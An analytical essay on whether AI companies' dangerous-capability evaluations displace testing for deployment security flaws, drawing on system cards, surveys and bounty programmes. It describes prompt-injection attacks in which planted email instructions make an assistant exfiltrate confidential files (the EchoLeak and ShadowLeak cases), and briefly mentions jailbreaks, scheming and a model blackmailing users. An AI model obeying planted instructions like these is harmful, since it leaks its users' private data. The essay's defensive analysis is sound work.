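# Do dangerous-capability evaluations crowd out attention to deployment security flaws?

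## What are the two kinds of testing?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before releasing it. Much of that testing concerns catastrophic risks. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable severe harm, for example by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Evaluators usually run it with the model's safeguards weakened or removed. A safeguard is any protection that a company adds to a model or product, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, a classifier (a separate program that blocks certain content), or a permission check before the model spends money.

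The same companies also ship their models inside browsers, coding tools and office software, and these products can have deployment security flaws. A deployment security flaw is a weakness in a released AI product that lets an attacker make it act against its user or operator, or leak their data. Looking for these flaws is more like ordinary computer security than the study of weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, lists intentional misuse and information security (which includes the theft of user data) as separate categories of risk.

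To say that work on dangerous capabilities crowds out work on deployment security flaws is to make a causal claim, that doing more of the first leads to less of the second than there would otherwise be. Counting the pages or staff devoted to each does not settle whether this happens, since a company might neglect the security of its products for reasons unrelated to its work on biological weapons risks.

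### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start from a threat model, a description of who would do the harm, what they already have and what stands in their way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures this as a ladder and a gate, where the gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible. The actor's money, expertise or laboratory form the ladder's existing rungs, and the model may add more. An impressive skill counts as dangerous only if it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm, so the same model can help a trained chemist a great deal and a novice hardly at all, or the reverse. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy and ordinary access to a commercial model,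 but no expertise in the field and no laboratory.

The company then needs a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability set in its safety policy that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic will consider another threshold, for AI research, met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The dangerous-capability evaluations used in this last area are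 autonomy evaluations, which test how far a model can act alone on long tasks, including AI research.

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose tasks that stand in for the threat. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends such proxies but notes that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real situations. In biology, for example, CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial had 153 participants work in a laboratory and found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages of the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a written protocol and a finished experiment are different proxies.

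In cybersecurity, the proxy resembles the real threat much more closely, because a test network works like any other network. Even so, the tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company then built a new internal version of the benchmark because it was concerned about contamination, meaning that the test questions may have been in the training data.

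A weak result may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can change a score greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of memory errors in software. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and structure. It then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators are more likely to draw out a model's best performance if they use a version without safety training, or train the model further on the dangerous task, which outsiders cannot do unless they steal or download the model.

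Companies make rather vague promises about such efforts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point because the developer says it seeks to equip its models with suitable scaffolding but does not justify its claim that its efforts match those of a real attacker. The developer also runs "early warning evaluations", which are meant to trigger far enough before the threshold to leave a safety buffer.

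The last step is to decide on safeguards. Because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, companies often ask whether they can rule a capability out. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule this out for Astra, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and expanded its testing of safeguards. On September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the Critical rating and stronger protections.

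So the evaluation changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it, which is a common outcome. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Sometimes a company sells the same capability with and without a safeguard. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that these two Anthropic products are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.

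### The poisoned email

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant with access to her mailbox and files to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions for the assistant to look for confidential files and send their contents to a certain web address. The assistant fails to distinguish these instructions from the worker's request and carries them out. The stranger obtains her files without logging in to anything, and she sees just a summary of her mail.

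A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, so that the model follows the attacker. It requires no weapons knowledge, only an assistant that can read private data and send information out.

Researchers at Aim Security built a working version of this attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. The victim did not have to click on anything, only to use Copilot for normal work after the email arrived. Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and it became public in June. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional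 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

That analysis also covers ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool with a Gmail account connected. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and her employer's monitoring could miss the theft. Such cases are difficult for defenders because each component does a legitimate job. Mail arrives, the assistant retrieves documents the user is allowed to see, and it opens a public web address.

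David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, somebody types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by marking the typed text as data, so the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no equivalent mark. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or filter out suspicious phrases, but an attacker can keep rephrasing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people, which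 leaves few suspicious phrases for a filter to catch.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can talk into using its privileges, and advises limiting the damage it can do. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the confidential files. This would stop the poisoned email, but it would also make the assistant less useful, because a large part of what customers pay for is its ability to combine incoming mail with internal documents.

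### Prompt injections, jailbreaks and ordinary bugs

A jailbreak is an input that a user employs to get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through text, and neither is a bug in the conventional software around the model.

| | Who attacks | Who suffers the harm | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An outsider who plants text that the model will read | The product's user or operator | The model's readiness to follow planted text, and the access the product gives it |
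| Jailbreak | The user | Usually third parties, such as the victims of a weapon or a cyberattack | Refusal training, classifiers and other safeguards against misuse |
| Ordinary software bug | Anyone who can reach the faulty code | The product's user or operator | The code around the model |

People in the field use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" less consistently than the table does. Reddy and Gujral include a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT among their examples of prompt injection. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as one method of reaching it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from "indirect" prompt injection, in which the instructions are in third-party content. Only the indirect kind corresponds to the poisoned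 email. It also fits the origin of the term as described in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), where the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

A single attack can combine several weaknesses. The EchoLeak email got past the classifier Copilot used to catch planted instructions. But the stolen data could leave only because a filter for outgoing links missed some of them and a trusted Microsoft service relayed the request. These last two weaknesses are close to ordinary bugs, and engineers can fix them the same way, so Microsoft could repair EchoLeak even though prompt injection in general remains unsolved.

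### Skill at attack and resistance to attack

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well a model attacks other people's systems. A prompt injection test measures whether the model itself can be attacked, for example through instructions hidden in an email. The word "cyber" in a company's test results can lead readers to confuse the two, but a high score on a cyber capability evaluation doesn't show whether such an email would work.

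GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difference because OpenAI reported both kinds of result at once. The model reached the Critical level of attacking skill. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect prompt injection attacks it withstood also rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures to about one eighteenth. (These are averages over single attacks, and an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed.) The model therefore became more dangerous to others but safer for its users. The two results are connected because an attacker who hijacks the model can also use its skills.

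An agent that refuses malicious requests can still be vulnerable to attack. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store purchases and travel booking. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker gets what they want. It was between 25% and 60% for every agent, including models that had looked safe on a benchmark of openly malicious requests.

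Those averages need careful reading because some of the five surfaces Zheng and colleagues tested presuppose an attacker who can already alter the agent's memory or its governing instructions. A surface is a setting in which a model can be attacked, such as a browser, a coding tool or a connected mailbox. Where the attacker could only plant text in the surroundings, such as a product description, the rates for in-store purchases were 16% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% for a Gemini 3 model, which are still high for an assistant with a credit card. None of the seven agents ran on the strongest models of late 2026.

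### Where jailbreaks belong

Jailbreaks lie between the two kinds of testing. A jailbreak is a security failure, because an attacker gets around a protection, but it also gives the attacker access to a dangerous capability. Jin and colleagues reflect this overlap by dividing misuse into three stages: what hazardous knowledge the model discloses, whether the attacker can bypass its defences, and how usable the resulting answer is. Across twelve commercial models, they found that those with similar knowledge of chemistry and biology differed markedly in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Their framework excludes prompt injection.

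Anthropic's policy has the same structure. For models past the weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to use classifiers, among other protections, and to continually assess the threat of jailbreaks through red teaming and bug bounties. The policy recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that its restrictions are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Once a model can help with weapons, the argument for releasing it depends on jailbreak resistance, so the dangerous-capability evaluation creates a demand for security testing. This demand does not automatically extend to the poisoned email, which threatens the user's files but does not affect whether a novice obtains a pathogen.

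Measures of crowding out depend on how researchers classify jailbreak tests. A company's efforts will look fairly balanced if these tests count as security work, but counting them as dangerous-capability work leaves much less for security. It is safer to count them separately.

Jailbreak tests and prompt injection tests use similar methods. OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and then used adaptive attackers, people or programs that probed the model, read its answers and adjusted their approach over several turns. Real attackers routinely adapt in this way, so tests against a fixed list tend to make a model's defenses look stronger than they are.

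### System cards, red-team reports and bug bounties

Most public knowledge of these tests comes from system cards, the documents in which companies report their safety tests of new models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to the LessWrong commentary on those models. In it, Anthropic reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released up to then, and raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Companies write their own cards and may revise them. OpenAI amended the card for GPT-6 Astra on three days in the month of its release, once to correct figures from a misconfigured health evaluation.

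Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A red-team report describes what the attackers in one exercise could reach, what they tried and what worked. Bengio and colleagues define red teaming as a search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, so you can't tell from the label alone which kind of testing took place. It covers both trying to extract weapons advice and planting instructions in emails. OpenAI stated in November 2025 that its internal and external teams had spent thousands of hours on prompt injection specifically.

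A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that fall within published rules. Anthropic uses bounties to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI also pays for reports of prompt injections if the researcher shows a realistic way an attack could expose a user's data.

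## What is being claimed, and by whom?

The complaint that AI companies neglect the security of their products comes from security engineers, academics who study AI policy, and researchers concerned with everyday harms. It usually combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsidedness: companies publish more about dangerous-capability evaluations than about deployment security flaws | Counts of tests and results across system cards, red-team reports and bug bounties | Similar detail on both, or some kinds of document that lean the other way |
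| Shortage: deployment security flaws get less work than their harm warrants | Losses that affordable extra testing would have prevented | Extra testing that finds little, or that would prevent more harm elsewhere |
| Crowding out: dangerous-capability evaluations cause the shortage | Security work that shrinks, or grows more slowly, because a company expands its capability evaluations | Equally weak product security at comparable companies that run few such evaluations |

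An imbalance in what companies publish doesn't establish a shortage of security work. A company has good reason to publish tests of whether its model could help someone build weapons, because its decision to release the model rests on them. It has equally good reason to keep quiet about an unfixed security flaw in its browser, so its publications may understate its security work. Nor is an even split of effort the right standard. In their expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite an international standard that recommends effort in proportion to expected harm. They add that decision-makers might also favour risks that available tools can reduce. Showing a shortage therefore requires estimating the harm from deployment security flaws and how much of it further testing would prevent.

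A shortage of attention to deployment security would not prove crowding out either. Even if it ran no biology tests, a company might neglect the security of its email assistant because it is in a hurry to release, because its customers bear the losses, or because nobody knows how to fix prompt injection.

### A security researcher's complaint

Joseph Lucas, a principal offensive security researcher at NVIDIA who works on AI, makes the complaint bluntly in *FAFO*, a short 2025 essay. For two years, Lucas writes, the industry asked its security specialists what new models could do, such as whether they could write malware and how good it was. Answering these questions took new skills and frameworks. Meanwhile, Lucas says, developers built the models into web services, computers and phones, and the industry fell behind on the policies and tools needed to secure them.

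Lucas defines security as managing the likelihood and impact of an event. Capability evaluations addressed the possible impact of a model. The likelihood of a catastrophe stayed low while models were hard for consumers to use directly, and it rose once developers put them into polished products. A product's other components can reduce or magnify the model's weaknesses, so Lucas concludes that measurements of the model alone give no assurance about the product. He also expects companies to swap the underlying model often, as they do with other software components, so a test of any one model would soon be out of date.

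The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot supports what he says about products, since it succeeded only with the help of weaknesses outside the model.

His history of the field is less well supported. Lucas gives no counts of staff, hours or tests, so the essay is testimony, though from someone well placed to observe the work. It does contain a possible mechanism for crowding out, since the people assessing models were security researchers who might otherwise have been securing products. But Lucas warns that most "AI Red Teams" concentrate on content safety, which usually means stopping a model from producing offensive or harmful text. If content safety took up most of the red teams' time, then weapons evaluations were at most part of the problem. He also doesn't want companies to stop studying models. He tells those who build them to "rock on" and asks evaluators to develop tools for whole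 systems.

### Does safety depend on the model or the product?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more general argument a year earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell the recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. To prevent a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

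McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a similar division from the standpoint of safety engineering. Engineers traditionally assess a system for the setting where people will use it, so for a self-driving car they consider the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid and colleagues call this downstream safety. Work on large AI models is mostly upstream, because researchers study what a model can do apart from any particular application.

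People who use Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to argue for more work on prompt injection overextend its argument. The essay is primarily about misuse, and they write that their argument applies "less strongly" to other failures, including prompt injection. A model asked to write a phishing email lacks the information it would need to refuse, whereas an assistant that reads a poisoned email has the attacker's instructions in its input and fails to treat them as untrusted. That failure is partly a weakness of the model, so developers can address it through training as well as by limiting what the assistant may do.

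This fits Cullen's (2024) argument, made in the reply *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) put more emphasis on the system in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, and want software outside the model to decide whether an action is properly authorized.

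Narayanan and Kapoor also want capability testing to continue. They would redirect red teaming towards early warning, so that defenders learn when models can automate a complex attack, from gathering information about a victim to hiding the traces. Dangerous-capability evaluations in cybersecurity do something close to this. They preferred outside testers because they doubted that developers would look very hard, given that a company that found its model useful for hacking would have to admit to releasing it anyway. OpenAI did admit this when it released GPT-6 Astra.

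People who study catastrophic risks accept much of the case for testing whole systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an evaluation can fail if it examines components separately when the danger comes from their combination, or if a deployment later gains more powerful tools. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some purpose. This one aimed to show that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The external reviewers found that it did not adequately describe either the AI system or the setting in which people would use it.

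The importance of the whole product is therefore a reason for companies to change how they test for both catastrophe and hijacking, but it isn't a basis for deciding how to divide their effort between the two.

### Which failures do researchers neglect?

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the most extensive count that critics can cite. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concerned training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and to problems in deployed products, and found matches in only 4%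 of the companies' papers.

This is good evidence of a gap in published research on deployed AI, but little evidence about deployment security flaws. The search covered medicine, finance, misinformation, hallucinations, copyright, advertising and hiring, persuasion, and disclosure standards. The search terms for misinformation included phishing, but none of the search terms included prompt injection. The study also excluded the companies' system cards, where they publish many of their dangerous-capability evaluations, so it could not compare the two kinds of testing directly.

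The figure for universities was also low, at 6%. Academics have no products to protect, so the companies' commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Another likely cause, which Strauss and colleagues mention, is that outsiders can't obtain the necessary records of deployed systems.

Other papers on neglected failures are similarly broad. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, argue that safety evaluations concentrate on dangerous capabilities and tendencies such as scheming, while tests of personal advice remain underdeveloped. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, and had another language model rate the safety of the answers. When they gave the rating model the circumstances of a highly vulnerable user, its typical score fell from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. This is a deployment failure, and perhaps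 a common one, but it involves no attacker, and better defences against prompt injection would not help.

Kasneci and Kasneci include prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory in a long list of failures, alongside excessive trust in AI and human oversight that exists only on paper. They think public discussion focuses too much on visible harms, dramatic misuse and hypothetical catastrophes. They state that the paper offers a framework and doesn't estimate how common the failures are, which is the figure most needed to support the claim that these failures get too little attention.

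These papers support a wider complaint that researchers know too little about what happens once people use AI products. Security may be one of the better-studied parts of that subject. In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind publishes a noticeable amount of research on privacy and security, which they attribute to its commercial interest in secure cloud products.

### Does worry about catastrophe displace other work?

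Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and an "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology, which treats the model itself as the source of danger and prioritizes speculative future catastrophes. This comes close to the crowding-out claim, but their count of papers cannot separate the two causes. A company hurrying to sell products would neglect research that might embarrass it even if none of its staff worried about extinction.

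A related argument in public debate is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into premises and questions its causal steps. Investment in AI may have grown as talk of existential risk spread, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did increase investment, it would not follow that anyone paid less attention to current harms.

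In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people exposed to accounts of existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes without becoming less concerned about current harms, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The review notes that this leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. This limit is important here because it is harder for an engineer to fit both kinds of work into the same week than for a person to worry about both risks. Whether companies have to choose between the two depends on how fixed their testing budgets are.

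### Why catastrophes might deserve more testing

Even if companies spend much more on dangerous-capability evaluations than on deployment security, they might be right to, because a rare catastrophe can outweigh many ordinary losses.

A survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some support to this view. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming no additional precautions, the experts on average gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance. AI security vulnerabilities, the category closest to deployment security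 flaws, was not among the five most severe risks.

The difference may be smaller than it appears from the ranking. When the experts assumed practical and cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and no risk on the list, including security vulnerabilities, fell below 5%. On those figures, dangerous capabilities are at most 2.4 times as likely as security vulnerabilities to cause a catastrophe.

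All of these numbers are opinions, and they are probably too high, because the experts rated only their own areas, where they may be unusually worried, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. One participant's comment on security is perhaps more informative than the averages. This expert thought opportunities for attack were growing faster than defences and expected frequent "substantial" incidents, which on the survey's scale means, for instance, financial losses of $1 million to $100 million. The expert thought a catastrophe was unlikely but plausible, for example through an attack on critical services.

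How much testing a risk deserves depends on more than its severity. In an invented example, a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe over five years is an expected loss of $1 billion, while a hundred hijacked assistants over the same period, each costing its owner $5 million, are a loss of $500 million. If another year of testing could either prevent half of the hijackings or reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, it would reduce expected losses by $250 million if spent on hijackings and by $100 million if spent on the catastrophe. Other figures could reverse the result. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how easy each risk would be to reduce, so their survey doesn't provide real figures for this comparison.

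Hijackings can be severe as well as common, because the attacker gains the agent's skills. As models get better at attacking networks, a flaw in a widely used product becomes a more plausible route to a very large loss, so a company that takes the severity argument seriously has a reason to test its products too.

### Do customers already pay for security?

Market pressure alone might make AI products secure. A business that loses confidential files through an AI assistant may change supplier, and the bad publicity may put off others. But when an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims are mostly not the developer's customers. According to Saeri and colleagues, a developer that restricts a dangerous capability puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. Voluntary effort and public pressure would then do more good on catastrophic risks,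 where customers give developers less reason to act.

Companies do seem to respond to buyers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that recent corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage a brand. Tarre (2026), in *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls*, reports that NVIDIA launched an alliance of technology and security organisations to work on AI security. Testing is also sold commercially. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a score for whether an agent is ready for use, built into software from ProofAgent.ai, the author's employer. Security suppliers have an interest in saying that deployment is the weak point, so their opinions are weaker evidence here than their expectation of finding buyers.

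However, customers can reward good security only if they can observe it. Even the victim of an attack like ShadowLeak may not notice the theft, and a buyer comparing two assistants has even less evidence. Lucas urges consumers to favor products that are secure and open enough for their security to be assessed, which suggests that most consumers don't already do so.

It can also be unclear which company is responsible for a flaw. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues generally assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models, but one expert objected that security vulnerabilities lie in the system, not the model, so whoever deploys the system should secure it. If the developer and the deployer each expect the other to secure it, a customer's complaint may not reach anyone who can fix the flaw.

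The market argument is therefore most convincing for large corporate customers that can demand test results and write penalties into contracts. If the argument is right, products sold to these customers should resist attack better than free consumer products built on the same models. If they don't, customer pressure is probably doing little to improve security.

### Can security wait until after release?

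Another argument for putting dangerous-capability evaluations first is that the limited time before a release should go to dangers that nobody can undo afterward. A company can't take back a weapons protocol that its model has given someone, or recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Many product flaws are easier to fix. Microsoft, for example, repaired EchoLeak, apparently before any attacker had used it.

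The argument assumes that tests before release find the dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover a system's unexpected capabilities, tendencies and limitations only after deployment. Early tests still catch some capabilities in time, but work on catastrophic risks has to continue after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still add classifiers or restrict access when someone finds a new danger.

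The assumption that flaws can wait is also only partly true, because the general weakness behind prompt injection has no patch like the one for EchoLeak. Another participant in Saeri and colleagues' survey called this weakness an architectural flaw and expected external safeguards to stop only some attacks.

Fixing a security flaw can't undo some of the losses it caused, such as a thief learning what is in a stolen file. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that once a model controls tools, a small misreading can alter data or permissions, or start an irreversible process.

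The case for waiting is good for ordinary bugs in a product that the company can update quickly. It is much weaker for giving an assistant access to private files, strangers' emails and the open web all at once. Once customers depend on that combination, the company will find it hard to withdraw, so the combination should be tested before release.

### The complaint in reverse

Some people believe companies neglect catastrophic risks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises public bounties as too narrow because they pay mainly for hijacked agents, leaked data and similar problems. Its author wants all companies to also pay for evidence that a model substantially helps with weapons of mass destruction, or that it schemes, for example by blackmailing its users.

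The author reasons that most companies already test extensively before release, so any catastrophe will presumably come from something those tests missed. The author concludes that companies should reward outsiders who find it first. This matches the Singapore Consensus's view of how often discoveries come late. It also reverses the patchability argument, because on this view catastrophic behaviour is what needs attention after release.

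The post itself shows that the neglect isn't complete. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for jailbreaks that extract biological information, though mostly from approved applicants who sign confidentiality agreements. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a reason for such secrecy: methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share. A researcher can safely demonstrate a hijacked mailbox on a test account, but a convincing demonstration that a model can help with a weapon might itself be dangerous to circulate. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving out scheming, since a researcher could often show that a model tried to blackmail someone without revealing how to make anything dangerous.

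One kind of document is not enough to show that companies' attention is lopsided. Someone who read only the public bounty rules might make the reverse complaint, that companies care more about hijacked agents than about weapons. Companies may be dividing the work, with specialists examining catastrophic capabilities in private and outsiders hunting for product flaws in public. That could be sensible, but outsiders can usually start attacking a product only once it is on sale, when its customers are already exposed to the same flaws.

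## What do system cards test and report?

System cards are a good place to check whether published testing is lopsided, because a company reports its dangerous-capability evaluations and its prompt injection tests in the same document. Counting the pages given to each is a crude check, but anyone can repeat it using the card's table of contents.

For consistency, we count a section's pages from the one with its heading to the one before the next heading of equal or higher rank. If two sections share a page, we count it toward the later one, so a page count can be off by about one. We classify tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, do AI research or carry out cyberattacks as dangerous-capability evaluations, and prompt injection tests as deployment security. We count jailbreak tests separately.

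### One card in detail

Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, 2026, is less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy fill pages 10 to 27. Two of those 18 pages explain the process, 11 cover chemical and biological weapons, 3 cover AI research, and 2 update the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment. The card covers cyber capability on pages 28 to 34, including a page of introduction, and prompt injection on pages 56 to 65.

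In total, 20 pages cover dangerous-capability evaluations (11 + 3 + 6) and 10 cover prompt injection. The first figure rises to 25 with the introductions and the misalignment update.

The number of separate tests is more even. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports five automated biology tests, four cyber tests and five prompt injection tests. In one biology test, the model tried to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. In another, it designed RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 human specialists. The prompt injection tests were external red teaming, a live bug bounty, and tests in a coding tool, on a computer desktop and in a browser.

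Most of the biology results concern Anthropic's second threshold, which covers new weapons and which Sonnet 5 did not reach. A model crosses it by replacing the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. These results take up 7 pages, compared with 2 for the first threshold, which covers help with known weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats Sonnet 5 as having passed the first threshold, so more evidence on that point would not change its safeguards.

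Anthropic also did less biology testing than usual because Sonnet 5 was weaker than existing models. It held no expert red-teaming sessions on biological weapons and ran no trials to measure how much the model helps human volunteers. But the card's prompt injection section is longer than those in either of the larger cards that Anthropic published over the next ten weeks. This difference makes sense because a weaker model adds little to what a weapon maker can already get from a stronger one, but its customers still need it to resist malicious instructions in an email.

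### Is the skew towards autonomy?

Autonomy evaluations take up 3 pages of this card, less than a third of the space for prompt injection, so they don't account for the card's imbalance. The section is short because Sonnet 5 did worse than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, and Anthropic had already decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold.

Anthropic uses "autonomy risks" for two scenarios, which makes the term confusing. In one, AI automates or greatly speeds up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. In the other, people rely heavily on a misaligned AI with access to sensitive assets, and it does something that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Evidence on the second scenario comes largely from a separate 31-page alignment assessment (pages 66 to 96), the longest section of the card.

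An alignment test mostly measures what a model tends to do rather than what it could do. The largest part of the alignment assessment is a 14-page automated audit of the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Another 3 pages cover the capability to evade safeguards, and in those tests Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded in acting stealthily.

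The published material therefore skews mainly towards alignment. But some of the 31 pages cover invented facts and misleading answers, which ordinary customers encounter, so not all of them count as work on catastrophe.

### Do newer cards look the same?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are organized almost the same way as the one for Sonnet 5. OpenAI orders its GPT-6 Astra card differently and puts dangerous-capability evaluations last, in a section on "preparedness".

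| Pages on | Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 11 | 12 | 16 | From page 71 |
| AI research | 3 | 5 | 9 | From page 71 |
| Skill at cyberattack | 6 | 9 | 6 | From page 71 |
| Jailbreaks | No separate section | 3 (cyber only) | 4 (cyber only) | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
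| Alignment | 31 | 41 | 49 | 51, including monitorability |

Dangerous-capability evaluations take up 3.7 times as many pages as prompt injection in the Opus 5 card, 3.4 times as many in the Fable 5.1 card, and twice as many in the Sonnet 5 card. But these evaluations cover three subjects, which average just over 10 pages each in the Fable 5.1 card. Prompt injection has 9 pages in that card, so Anthropic gives it about as much space as a typical dangerous capability. The more obvious gap is that none of the three Anthropic cards has a section on ordinary software bugs in the products built around the model.

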